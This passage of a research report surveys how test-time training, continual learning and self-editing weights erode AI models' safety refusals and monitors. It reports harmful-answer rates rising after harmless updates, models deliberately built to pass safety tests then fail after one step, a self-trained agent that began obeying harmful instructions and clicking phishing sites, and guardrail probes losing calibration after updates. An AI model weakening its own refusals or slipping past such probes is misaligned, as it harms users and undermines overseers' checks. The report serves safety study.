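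Temporary updates can also have lasting effects through training data, though more slowly. If the company logs conversations and later trains on them, as Cursor does, answers written by thousands of discarded models can shape the next θ, the weights from which every user's model starts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes methods that deliberately make temporary information persist. Some turn reasoning that a model would normally discard into small persistent memories, and others give the model a periodic "sleep" phase in which it moves recent experience into its long-term weights.

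A provider may also keep adapters to save the cost of training them again. If a hundred tenants in the same building upload the same lease, it makes sense to train one adapter and reuse it. An update meant for one answer then lasts as long as the cache does, and a fault in it affects all hundred tenants. A provider that promises to reset the model after each answer would have to include the cache in that promise.

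The remaining gap is in separating users who are online at the same time. Servers normally process many requests together in a batch, which is simple when all of them read the same fixed weights. With test-time training, each request has private weights that change as it runs, and Yang warns that naive batching can corrupt them. RW-TTT labels every step with the request that owns it, the version of that request's weights, and whether the step reads or writes them, and it never mixes reads and writes in one batch. A write produces a new version that stays invisible until the system commits it to its owner. If the write fails, the earlier version remains valid.

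Yang tested this on long-document tasks. The batched system scored 76.41 against 76.30 for one-at-a-time processing at 32,000 tokens, and the scores were identical at 64,000. The system also handled all five ownership and version faults that Yang introduced deliberately. Five is a small sample, and Yang has not tested serving across several machines, which is how large providers would probably run it. If such a fault got through, one user's update would affect another user's answer, and resetting afterwards would be too late to prevent this.

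### Bounded and legible updates

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, further distinguishes persistent updates by how bounded and how legible they are. Unbounded updates let a model drift arbitrarily far from the version that the developer tested. Legible updates let people read what the system has learned. Text notes are legible, and weight changes mostly aren't, although interpretability research may change that. Subramani and colleagues think that nearly all the risks they discuss are much more severe when updates are unbounded and opaque, because people then can't read the updates to detect a change in the model's goals or simply delete the memories that caused it.

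The tenant's update is bounded because it starts from θ₀ and takes only a few steps, but it is hard to interpret. An agent's notes are readable, but refusals still fell by 45 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Readable notes help only if somebody reads them and recognizes the problem, and a list of sensible debugging strategies doesn't look like a problem.

An update can also persist while staying bounded. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) confines changes to a limited space around the shipped weights, so the file that the developer distributes never changes. This space fills up with use. In a sequence of four updates, each could store about 82.5% as much as the one before, and at that rate a model would use up 90% of its lifetime capacity within twelve updates. By the end of the sequence, the model had kept 31% of its recall of the first task, so updates within the limit can still overwrite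 earlier learning. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), which set no such limit, found a milder, gradual decline in performance on earlier tasks as a model made more edits to itself. Neither experiment tested refusals, but a model's safety training is also earlier learning, so later updates might weaken it too.

Because of these risks, Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer unbounded, opaque updates to the general public. They find it plausible that companies would keep such systems mostly internal and release tested snapshots, but only if neither open-source competition nor regulators push the other way. Subramani and colleagues are unsure how likely that is. They expect open-source developers to release systems with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread, and they think companies may follow if those systems turn out to be much more capable.

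### Losing the last move

Safety training comes near the end of a model's development, and afterward only deliberate retraining by the developer or a customer can undo it. Subramani and colleagues call this the last-mover advantage and argue that continual learning removes it. They credit the concern to Samuel Knoche's post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*. Per-query updates also remove the advantage, because every answer comes from weights that changed after safety training. Resetting the weights after each query at least limits the change to one query's update.

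One consequence is that tests before release are less informative about the models people use, as the previous section argued. Another is that a model that keeps learning from documents during use can pick up dangerous material that the developer filtered out of its training text. Not everyone thinks this matters much. In a small survey by Subramani and colleagues, one AI safety researcher said filtering is already less important now that many agents can search the web, and two others said filtering would still shape a model's early concepts and tendencies.

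Weight updates can also make monitors less reliable. Some developers use a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags suspicious requests, with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms at a set rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that weight updates can push the false-alarm rate off its target. It recommends running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model to remeasure the rate, which takes no new labelling. Correcting the threshold restores the target false-alarm rate, but not the share of harmful requests that the probe used to catch. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and was calibrated on the released version may likewise flag tasks that the model has since learned to do properly, or miss new kinds of failure.

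Cursor can undo its latest update every five hours. Each version serves many users during that time, so the company evaluates it before release. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could also add a little character training before each release to reinforce the values and manner they want. When the weights change for every query, any test or repair has to happen after the update and before the answer, while the user waits. An update that millions of people share for an afternoon may therefore get more testing than one that a single customer uses for a few seconds.

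## What harmless updates on the prompt do to refusals

How much an untested, seconds-long update matters depends partly on what ordinary updates do to refusals. The tenant with the lease isn't trying to weaken the model, and the server trains on whatever text arrives. In one arm of their study, Antonelli and colleagues had the model train on the user's request, with nothing added, and then answer it. Several models became more willing to give harmful answers, though by less than the study's headline figure. The requests were harmful, so the experiment covers only part of what would happen in ordinary use.

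### Training on the request alone

The main test uses 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with one to ten gradient steps on each request and ten sampled answers afterwards. The training text contained no answer of any kind, and the loss skipped the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Antonelli and colleagues used LoRA adapters on seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and in the five smaller models they also tried updating all the weights. This table gives the any-of-ten rate under LoRA, in per cent:

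| Model | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

Antonelli and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 4% to 17%. The 17% averages each model's worst result over the four step counts, and the worst count differs between models. It is one step for Qwen2.5 7B and ten for Llama3 70B. A provider has to fix the number of steps in advance, and no single choice gives 17%, since one step gives about 13% and ten steps give under 6%. Taking the worst of four noisy results would also raise the average by a couple of points even if the training had no effect. Gemma 7B's worst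 result after an update, 8%, is lower than its 10% before any update.

Each request counts for two percentage points. The number of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from two to four for Llama3 70B, which could easily be chance. For Qwen2.5 7B it rose from one to 19, too large a rise to be chance. After one step, 89 of Qwen2.5 7B's 500 answers were harmful, so it answered those 19 requests harmfully nearly half the time. The whole rise in the average share of such requests at one step comes from the three smaller Qwen models. The average for the other four fell from 4.5% to 2.5%. Across all seven models, the share of answers that were harmful rose from about 1.2% to 6.5%.

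Updating all the weights gave similar results, with Llama3 8B reaching 24%. Gemma 7B reached 18%, although with an adapter its rate never rose above the starting point.

The effect also appeared on two further sets of requests. On the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, another public collection, the average any-of-ten rate rose from 4.7% to 19.6% after one step and was 8.6% after ten. The other set has 48 requests about making drugs, explosives and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Qwen3 32B, whose rate hadn't changed on the first set, answered five of these before any update, ten after one step and twelve after five steps. Llama3 70B never answered more than one. Antonelli and colleagues describe the larger models as resilient, but they didn't tune the training settings for these two models and gave them thinner adapters than the rest, so the updates may have been weaker.

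### Steps or learning rates?

In most of the models, the damage peaks at one or two steps and then fades. The learning rate probably explains much of this. Antonelli and colleagues used a different learning rate for each step count, usually a higher one when there were fewer steps. In all five models whose weights they updated in full, the any-of-ten rate peaked at the step count with the highest learning rate. Llama3 8B is the most informative case because its learning rate wasn't highest at one step. With an adapter, its learning rates at one, two, five and ten steps were 4, 8, 5 and 2 × 10⁻⁵, and its any-of-ten rates were 0%, 22%, 22% and 2%. The adapter's scaling also changed, so this is only suggestive. Longer training can also garble a model's answers, and Antonelli and colleagues counted garbled answers as safe.

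Updates on data chosen to weaken refusals do far more damage in almost every model. Antonelli and colleagues tuned their settings for that case, then reused the same settings on plain requests. A provider would instead tune for better answers, which might lead to gentler or stronger updates. The experiment also doesn't measure whether the updates on plain requests improved the model's performance on any task.

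The plain-request update produced no harmful answers from Qwen3 8B or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b after five or ten steps on Tinker, the commercial fine-tuning service. That is close to the 2% the researchers measured for Qwen3 8B on their own machines at the same step counts. Tinker does not show users the scaling factor that sets how strongly an adapter acts, so the same learning rate may have changed the weights by a different amount than in the researchers' own runs.

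Antonelli and colleagues also tried 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics, of the kind that cautious models sometimes refuse. Llama3 8B refused 30% of them before any update and 10% after two steps with an adapter. Most of the other models also refused somewhat less. Antonelli and colleagues conclude that the update makes a model more compliant in general and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some users would consider fewer refusals of harmless requests an improvement. Qwen2.5 7B doesn't fit the general pattern. Its harmful answers rose the most on the main test, but after one step it also refused more of the harmless requests, 6.8% compared with 2.4% before.

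### A harmless update before a harmful request

In all the results so far, the model trained on the harmful request itself. That is the right test for a user who types a harmful question into a system that adapts to every prompt. It is a poor test for a harmful question that follows an update on a harmless document, such as a lease, which could happen if the server keeps one adapter for a whole conversation. It is also a poor test for a short harmful request at the end of a long document, where nearly all the text in the update is harmless.

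Antonelli and colleagues updated models on harmless worked examples, drawn from general instructions and maths problems, but only to measure how often a detector raised false alarms. The detector checks whether an update has made harmful answers more probable, and it flagged at most 2% of the harmless updates. The researchers didn't test the updated models on harmful requests. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* comes closest to such a test. It applies one gradient step on unrelated harmless data and then runs safety tests, but the failures it reports are in models trained beforehand to be fragile.

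Most of the remaining evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples and many more steps. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits Qi and colleagues (2023) with discovering that fine-tuning on harmless data, in this case a general collection of instructions and answers called Alpaca, can partly undo safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists similar findings since then, including a Llama 2 model that became less safe after training on grade-school maths problems.

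Later studies disagree about how badly harmless updates damage refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples for about 25 gradient steps. Updating all the weights raised the harmful-answer rate from 6% to 75%. Extra safety training beforehand didn't help. A version first trained on 256 additional safety examples went from 0% to 86%.

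Guan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on 100 random harmless examples, and the harmfulness of its answers barely changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, its answers averaged 1.18 before training, 1.13 after training on Alpaca and 1.21 after training on a similar collection. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three newer models on ordinary Alpaca data for 300 steps, and the models still scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench.

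The size of the update probably explains much of the disagreement. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights on 100 examples, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%, so the training had damaged much more than refusals. When they trained a LoRA adapter on the same examples, MMLU stayed at 68% and the harmful-answer rate was 2.4%, lower than before training. After 5,000 examples, the rate with the adapter reached 45%. A per-query adapter trained for a few steps is closer to the 100-example case, while an adapter that a provider keeps training for months is closer to the 5,000-example case.

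How a model learned to refuse also affects whether its refusals survive a harmless update. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual safety training, stayed at 0.12 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after LoRA training on 400 harmless conversations. The paper's own versions of the model had instead learned safety from detectors that read their internal activity. Two of them started out slightly safer, at 0.08 and 0.09, but the same harmless training raised their scores to 0.91 and 0.83. Testing before the update would have ranked these two as safer than the ordinary model.

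### Why refusals give way

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) divides the explanations into those about the model and those about the training data. The best-known explanation about the model comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which argued that current safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. A model that opens with "Here is" instead of "I can't" goes on to help much as it would have before safety training. If this is right, a small shift in a few probabilities is enough to change the whole answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares a model before and after safety training to find the tokens that matter most, then tries to hold their probabilities steady during fine-tuning.

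Guan and colleagues found that training Llama 2 on harmless examples with answers shorter than four tokens weakened its safety far more than training on longer answers did. Training on such short answers targets almost only the opening of a response. It also made the model worse at ordinary tasks and inclined to reply in a word or two.

In roughly the reverse test, Guo and colleagues made every answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights further. Harmless training had raised the harmful-answer rate to 60% in one version of Llama 3.1, and the refusal phrase lowered it to 2%. In another version, the rate fell only from 86% to 35%, so the opening words can't fully explain the increase in harmful answers.

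In the same study, a signal in favour of refusing still built up through the middle layers after harmless training, but a signal in favour of complying rose earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 97% of the margin by which refusing had previously won. Ten safety examples then brought harmful answers back to 0%. The harmless training therefore seems to have overridden refusals more than erased them. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports something similar in models trained on harmless reasoning problems. Their written reasoning often identifies a request as one to refuse, then arrives at a justification for helping.

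The first-tokens explanation doesn't easily explain what happens when a model trains on the request alone, because the training text contains no answer. The update can affect the answer's opening words only through weights that the request and the answer share. Elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to slide back towards its original training, may explain the effect. The original training used vastly more data than safety training did, and it consisted of the same task as predicting the next word of a user's text, so training on the request might pull a model back in that direction. The results of Antonelli and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, but their experiments didn't test it.

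Some explanations focus on the training data, because harmless examples vary widely in their effect on a model. Wang and colleagues argue that the damage comes from examples that replace a refusal with an answer, even when the question is harmless and only sounds dangerous. The model learns to stop refusing, and this can carry over to harmful requests. One of their models refused only 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions before training, so few of those examples could replace a refusal, which fits the small effect that Alpaca had in their tests. But a pharmacist who adapts a model on answered questions about overdoses could include such examples by accident.

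Guan and colleagues think the damage comes mostly from outliers, unusual examples that move the weights a long way. Training on a hundred outliers from Alpaca took Llama 2's score to about 3.5, compared with 1.1 for a hundred random examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the same idea for protection, filtering a large public training set to remove the 20% of examples whose gradients most resemble those of unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues found that outliers aren't necessary for the damage. In Llama 3.1, the 100 Alpaca examples that looked safest by this kind of measure still raised the harmful-answer rate above 50%, compared with 63% to 83% for random ones. Their heavy full-weight training may have been enough to do damage with any data.

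Outliers could matter more in test-time training than in fine-tuning, because a fine-tuning run averages an unusual example with hundreds of others, whereas a per-query update may train on that example alone. Most harmless documents might then leave refusals intact while an occasional one weakened them seriously, and a test on a few dozen documents could easily miss it.

Overfitting, or learning a few examples too closely, is another possible cause. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Attack via Overfitting* that it can remove a model's refusals even when the few examples are harmless. Ten steps on a single request are an extreme case of overfitting, yet the prompt-only experiment showed less damage after ten steps than after one. However, the ten-step runs used lower learning rates, and garbled answers counted as safe, so the experiment may have missed an effect.

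*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) rejects the common belief that fine-tuning inevitably harms safety, and attributes most of the harm to poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%. This fits the prompt-only experiment, where the damage varied with the learning rate, and it is encouraging because a provider of test-time training controls these settings.

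*DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral, which had the weakest safety training of the models it covers, became substantially less safe even at a cautious learning rate of 0.00002. Higher learning rates also generally gave better accuracy on the task the model was learning, so a provider that tunes its updates purely for accuracy would tend to pick settings that are worse for refusals.

### Should one step be safer than ten?

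Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how the damage grows as training continues. On their account, a safety behaviour depends on a small number of directions in the space of all possible weight changes. If an update moves the weights by Δθ, the loss of alignment is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction affects the model's safe answers. F is large in a few sensitive directions and close to zero in the rest. Training on unrelated material starts out almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so at first it costs very little. But the path of training curves towards them, and movement along them grows with the square of the training time, t. The cost grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the length of training multiplies the damage by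 16, and going from one step to ten multiplies it by 10,000.

If the theory is right, one update step on a lease should be nearly harmless. The prompt-only experiment found most of its damage after one or two steps, but it updated on harmful requests, whose gradients may point straight into the sensitive directions from the start. The theory also assumes very small steps, and its t⁴ law is only a lower limit on damage, so damage could arrive sooner. A direct test would update models for one to ten steps on ordinary documents at a fixed learning rate, then give them harmful requests.

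## Updates learned from the model's own answers

Several newer methods train the model on its own output instead of on text that someone else wrote, such as a lease or a user's request, so nobody has to supply data or correct answers. The model's existing habits, including refusing harmful requests, then help determine how its weights change.

### Learning by majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known of these methods, test-time reinforcement learning. It handles each question in four steps:

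1. The model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Software extracts the final result from each answer, and the most common result becomes the label, a stand-in for the correct answer.
3. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. To save computation, only 32 of the 64 take part.

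Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, without anyone showing it a correct answer. It was trained on labels chosen by a vote among its own answers, and these were often wrong. At the start of one run, only 37% of the labels were correct, yet 92% of the individual rewards were. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so when the label is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it and still correctly receive a reward of 0.

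Zuo and colleagues report accuracy but no test of refusals. They also let the updates accumulate over ten passes through a set of 500 problems and 80 passes through a smaller, harder set. The weights used to answer one question have therefore been trained on the others, so the method isn't strictly per query and belongs with the persistent updates.

### Sixty-four votes on a harmful request

A mathematics question has a right answer, and a vote among the model's own answers can be used to guess it. For a harmful request, the vote only gives the model's most common response.

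Suppose a model refuses a certain request 60% of the time and complies the other 40%. Refusal becomes the label if at least 33 of the 64 answers are refusals, which happens with probability

Σ (from k = 33 to 64) C(64, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁶⁴⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.93

If the model refuses 60% of the time, refusal becomes the label in about 93% of votes, compliance wins about 4%, and the remaining 3% are ties. If the model refuses 40% of the time, refusal becomes the label in only about 4% of votes. A 20-point difference in how often the model refuses therefore becomes a difference of almost 90 points in how often refusal is the label it learns from.

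Zuo and colleagues used GRPO, a training algorithm that subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the spread. If 60% of the answers are refusals and the majority vote makes refusal the label, each refusal scores about +0.8 and each compliant answer about −1.2, so the update pushes the model towards refusing. Once the model refuses 70% of the time, refusal is the majority answer in more than 99.9% of votes. A model that started at 40% refusals would move towards complying.

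*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error in such votes. Sometimes the model's most likely answer is wrong, and sometimes a different answer happens to win among the 64 samples. Taking more samples reduces only the second kind of error. For the model that refuses 40% of the time, the 4% of votes that refusal wins are sampling errors, though desirable ones. With 256 samples they would almost disappear, and the model would learn to comply even more reliably.

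The same feedback loop occurs in mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how popular wrong answers earn rewards and gain votes in each round, and uses external tools to check answers before rewarding them. Running code can check a sum, but deciding whether to refuse a request takes judgment, so that check would need a person or another model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong. Such a rule might prevent an update when answers to a request split 60–40, but it wouldn't protect a model that complies with a harmful request 95% of the time.

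The 64-vote example counts all refusals as one answer and all compliant replies as another. Real systems compare the exact results the software extracts, and this changes which answer wins.

### What five small models learned

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two Qwen and three Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The models learned from competition mathematics problems for 250 steps, with 64 votes per problem. Before and after this training, the researchers measured how often the models gave harmful answers to three collections of harmful requests. The requests were worded to get past refusals, so some starting rates are high.

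Learning from mathematics alone had little effect. The rate changed by three percentage points or less in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. The only large change was in Llama 3B, whose rate on one collection fell from 35% to 5%. This fall was in the safe direction, but Khattar and colleagues don't explain it.

They then added 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public collection, to the mathematics problems. They trained for 350 steps so that the models would still see as much mathematics as before. This table gives the harmful-answer rate on one of the collections, and the share of mathematics problems solved, in per cent:

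| Model | Harmful answers before | After maths only | After maths and instructions | Maths score before | After maths only | After maths and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 38 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 25 | 24.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 1B | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3B | 4–5 | 4 | 20 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 16.9 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 |

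The harmful-answer rate rose by 2 to 16 points even though nothing in the stream was harmful, which is probably the study's most worrying result for an ordinary service. Khattar and colleagues think that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to comply in general, much as ordinary fine-tuning can. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The software takes the last token of each answer as its vote, so on an open-ended instruction it rewards answers that happen to end alike, which has little to do with following the instruction well.

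The rises of two or three points may be noise, because starting rates also vary between experiments. Khattar and colleagues report a starting rate for Llama 1B of 20% in one experiment and 6% in another on the same collection, perhaps because the test requests differed. The rises of 11, 13 and 16 points are harder to dismiss.

When the researchers mixed harmful requests into the mathematics problems, the models mostly became safer. The rate of harmful answers to unseen requests of the same kind fell in 13 of the 15 combinations and stayed the same in one. It rose only for Qwen 1.5B on one collection, from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues call both outcomes amplification because, they argue, the update strengthens whatever the model already tended to do.

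In all 15 combinations, the safer models gained 1.5 to 14 points less in mathematics than they had from training on mathematics alone, and in eight they ended up worse than before any training. Some had started to use the same stock phrases for every problem. Llama 1B often replied "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", whether or not the answer was 0. A judge would count a reply like that to a harmful request as harmless, so part of the improvement in safety may come from models losing the ability to answer much. The study measured only harmful answers and mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

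### Why refusals win the vote

Amplification alone can't explain two of the results. Qwen 0.5B gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests in one collection before training and to none afterwards. Llama 8B went from 90% to 88% on the same collection. If training always amplified the most common behaviour, both rates should have risen.

Khattar and colleagues trace the asymmetry to how the software reads the votes. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so their last tokens match. Harmful answers vary much more, so their votes split. Suppose again that a model refuses 40% of the time, always with the same ending, while its compliant answers divide evenly among 20 different endings. Out of 64 votes, refusal gets about 26 and each compliant ending about two, so refusal wins practically every time. When all compliant answers counted as one, refusal won only 4% of the time.

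The scatter that helps correct answers win in mathematics therefore also helps refusals win here. But this protection is accidental, and a provider could easily remove it while trying to improve the system. If the software grouped answers by meaning, it would count all the compliant ones together, and a model that usually complied would learn to comply more. Even the present software would not protect against harmful requests that have a one-word answer.

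Khattar and colleagues also tried changing how the software handles answers that aren't numbers. One version gave all such answers the same blank label, which strengthened refusals in some early runs but not consistently across models and collections. Another gave the model no reward unless the majority answer was a number. With this rule, Qwen 0.5B no longer learned from harmful requests, so its refusals stayed about the same and it kept its gains in mathematics. The rule suits a service for mathematics, but a general assistant would learn almost nothing under it. Even with the rule, prompts designed to exploit the method considerably increased harmful answers in some models.

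In the notation θ′ = T(θ, D; λ), the code that extracts an answer is part of T. This code can determine whether a model drifts towards refusing or complying, though it is a few lines long and few people would think of it as a safety feature.

### Training data that the model writes

Besides learning from answers it has already given, as in majority voting, a model can write new training text for itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* introduces SEAL, a framework in which the model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it, and the system trains an adapter on this list. Beforehand, a separate round of reinforcement learning teaches the model to write more useful lists by rewarding a list if the updated model can then answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

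Training Qwen2.5-7B on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, barely more than without training. Adding the model's own lists raised this to 39.7%, and lists written after the reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly better than lists from the much larger GPT-4.1. On a small set of grid puzzles, the model chose its learning rate and number of training passes as well as its adaptation data. Learning rates affect how well a model's refusals survive training, but SEAL's reward depends only on whether the model gets the task right, and the paper doesn't measure safety.

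*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) lists several methods that followed SEAL. One searches over a wider range of templates and adapter settings. Another trains an adapter on the model's own attempts, which the model itself evaluates, then merges the adapter into the weights and continues with the updated model. The paper's comparison covers how each method changes the weights but leaves out safety.

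In a related method, Absolute Zero, a model invents coding tasks and then learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps of this training. They also compared published models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves. Safety declined in every case, including for a model with 70 billion weights that had practised planning tasks. Another model, a computer-use agent, chose its own exercises based on its recent failures. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

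Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) measured the decline in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. They trained three small models for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and with a second method in which models learn mathematics from problems they generate. At the start, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Refusal rates fell 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and settled at about 70% to 75%.

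These results seem at odds with Khattar and colleagues' finding that 250 steps of training on mathematics left harmful answers almost unchanged. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 1B, but Khattar and colleagues used problems from real competitions, unlike the other study, and the training settings may have differed too. The studies also measured different things, since a model that stops refusing may write something useless rather than harmful. Until someone runs both kinds of training with the same tests, I'd treat "learning mathematics is safe" as a finding about only one method and its settings.

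In self-distillation, one copy of the model answers with extra material in its prompt, and another copy learns to give similar answers without that material. Developers can use this for safety training. *EOPSA* (2026) gives the first copy hidden hints to refuse harmful requests outright and to answer harmless ones without adding warnings. *PolicyAlign* (2026) puts a safety policy in the prompt. The harmful-answer rate on AdvBench fell to 0% for all three models trained this way. They also refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous than models trained by other methods did.

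This shows that learning from its own answers can strengthen a model's refusals when the prompt asks for them. It is much weaker evidence about a per-query update. For example, if a provider distilled the tenant's lease into an adapter, the first copy's prompt would contain the lease but no instructions about harmful requests.

### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues showed that a model can improve itself without a training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session with gradients switched off. In each session the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its internal activity. Its main weakness was that it often failed to stop generating text. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the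 limit of 16,384 tokens.

In the first eight sessions that included an independent check on reserved problems, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted it in three. The best edit made the model 6.6 points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen. It simply raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, and it left fewer answers unfinished. Smaller models did badly with the same tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model withdrew edits that had ruined it, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

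The sessions take hours, so this isn't yet practical for answering a single query, and an operator would want to keep an edit that took that long to make. Fan and colleagues tested performance on mathematics and, in a separate experiment on repairing damaged weights, on images, but they didn't measure safety. They call for people to evaluate every new version a model makes of itself, for safety as well as for the task, and to confirm it before use.

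In an earlier session, the model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction that separated them, and slightly weakened that direction in one layer. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that refusals in language models also depend on a single direction. If the two directions overlapped, an edit intended to make answers finish could weaken refusals. A mathematics test wouldn't detect this, which is a reason to test refusals as well.

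Zhang and Li let the edited model write the next edit. They ran five rounds on Qwen3.8-27B. In each round, eight separate sessions each produced one candidate edit, and the system kept the candidate that did best on 500 hidden problems if it beat the current model. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%.

Their system has real safeguards. The model's code runs without network access, the model can't read the problems used to decide whether to keep its edit, and people can read or undo every accepted edit. The system also limits each edit to 10% of the size of the matrix it changes, but that limit is loose. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the edit to one layer changed that layer's two matrices by only 0.6% and 0.1% and still had a measurable effect.

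None of these safeguards checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and Zhang and Li report no safety test. An edit can also be kept for a very small gain. In the third round, the winning edit improved accuracy by 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. The model that wrote the fourth edit therefore included a change with almost no demonstrated benefit and an unknown effect on its refusals.

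## Why good behaviour before an update does not guarantee it after

Questioning a model with the starting weights θ, however thoroughly, cannot guarantee how it will behave after even one gradient step, so it cannot replace testing the updated models. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., ICML 2026) proves this by showing that two models can give the same answer to every question and still respond differently to the same update. The paper also describes language models built to pass the usual tests and then fail after one harmless step. The ordinary models in the same experiments mostly did not fail, so the paper is better evidence that such failures can happen than that they are common.

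### Aligned before and aligned after

The definitions start from a list O of forbidden pairs. Each pair joins an input x to an output y that the model must never give in reply, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a text that supplies them. A model has static alignment if it gives none of these outputs:

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

Post-update alignment also depends on an update set V, the examples that the model trains on next. The model must still avoid every forbidden output after one gradient step on V, whatever the size of the step. A step of size zero changes nothing, so post-update alignment implies static alignment. Bakman and colleagues treat staying aligned after one step as a minimum requirement, since fine-tuning takes many steps.

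Taken literally, both definitions set a stricter standard than developers meet. A model fails if it gives one forbidden answer, and every ordinary model in the experiments answered some harmful requests before any update. Requiring alignment to survive a step of any size is also strict, because a large enough step ruins any model. The proof works for whatever step size the provider has chosen, so it doesn't rely on large steps.

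### Two models with the same answers

A model with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, illustrates the idea behind the proof. Model A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and model B has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both multiply their input by 1, so they give the same output for every input.

Each model now takes one training step on a single example, x = 1 with target 2, using the loss ½(f − 2)² and a step size of 0.01. Both models output 1, so both have an error of −1. The gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is the error times w₁, so each weight grows by 0.01 times the other.

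| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) before | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output for x = 1 before | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −10) |
| Weights after | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output for x = 1 after | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Output for x = 3 after | 3.06 | 6.00 |

One update moves model A's answer 2% of the way to the target and model B's answer all the way. The update doubles a small weight in B that is multiplied by a large one. B's answer to 3 also doubles, to 6, although 3 wasn't in the training data. No test before the update would have given a reason to prefer A to B, even if 6 were a forbidden answer to 3.

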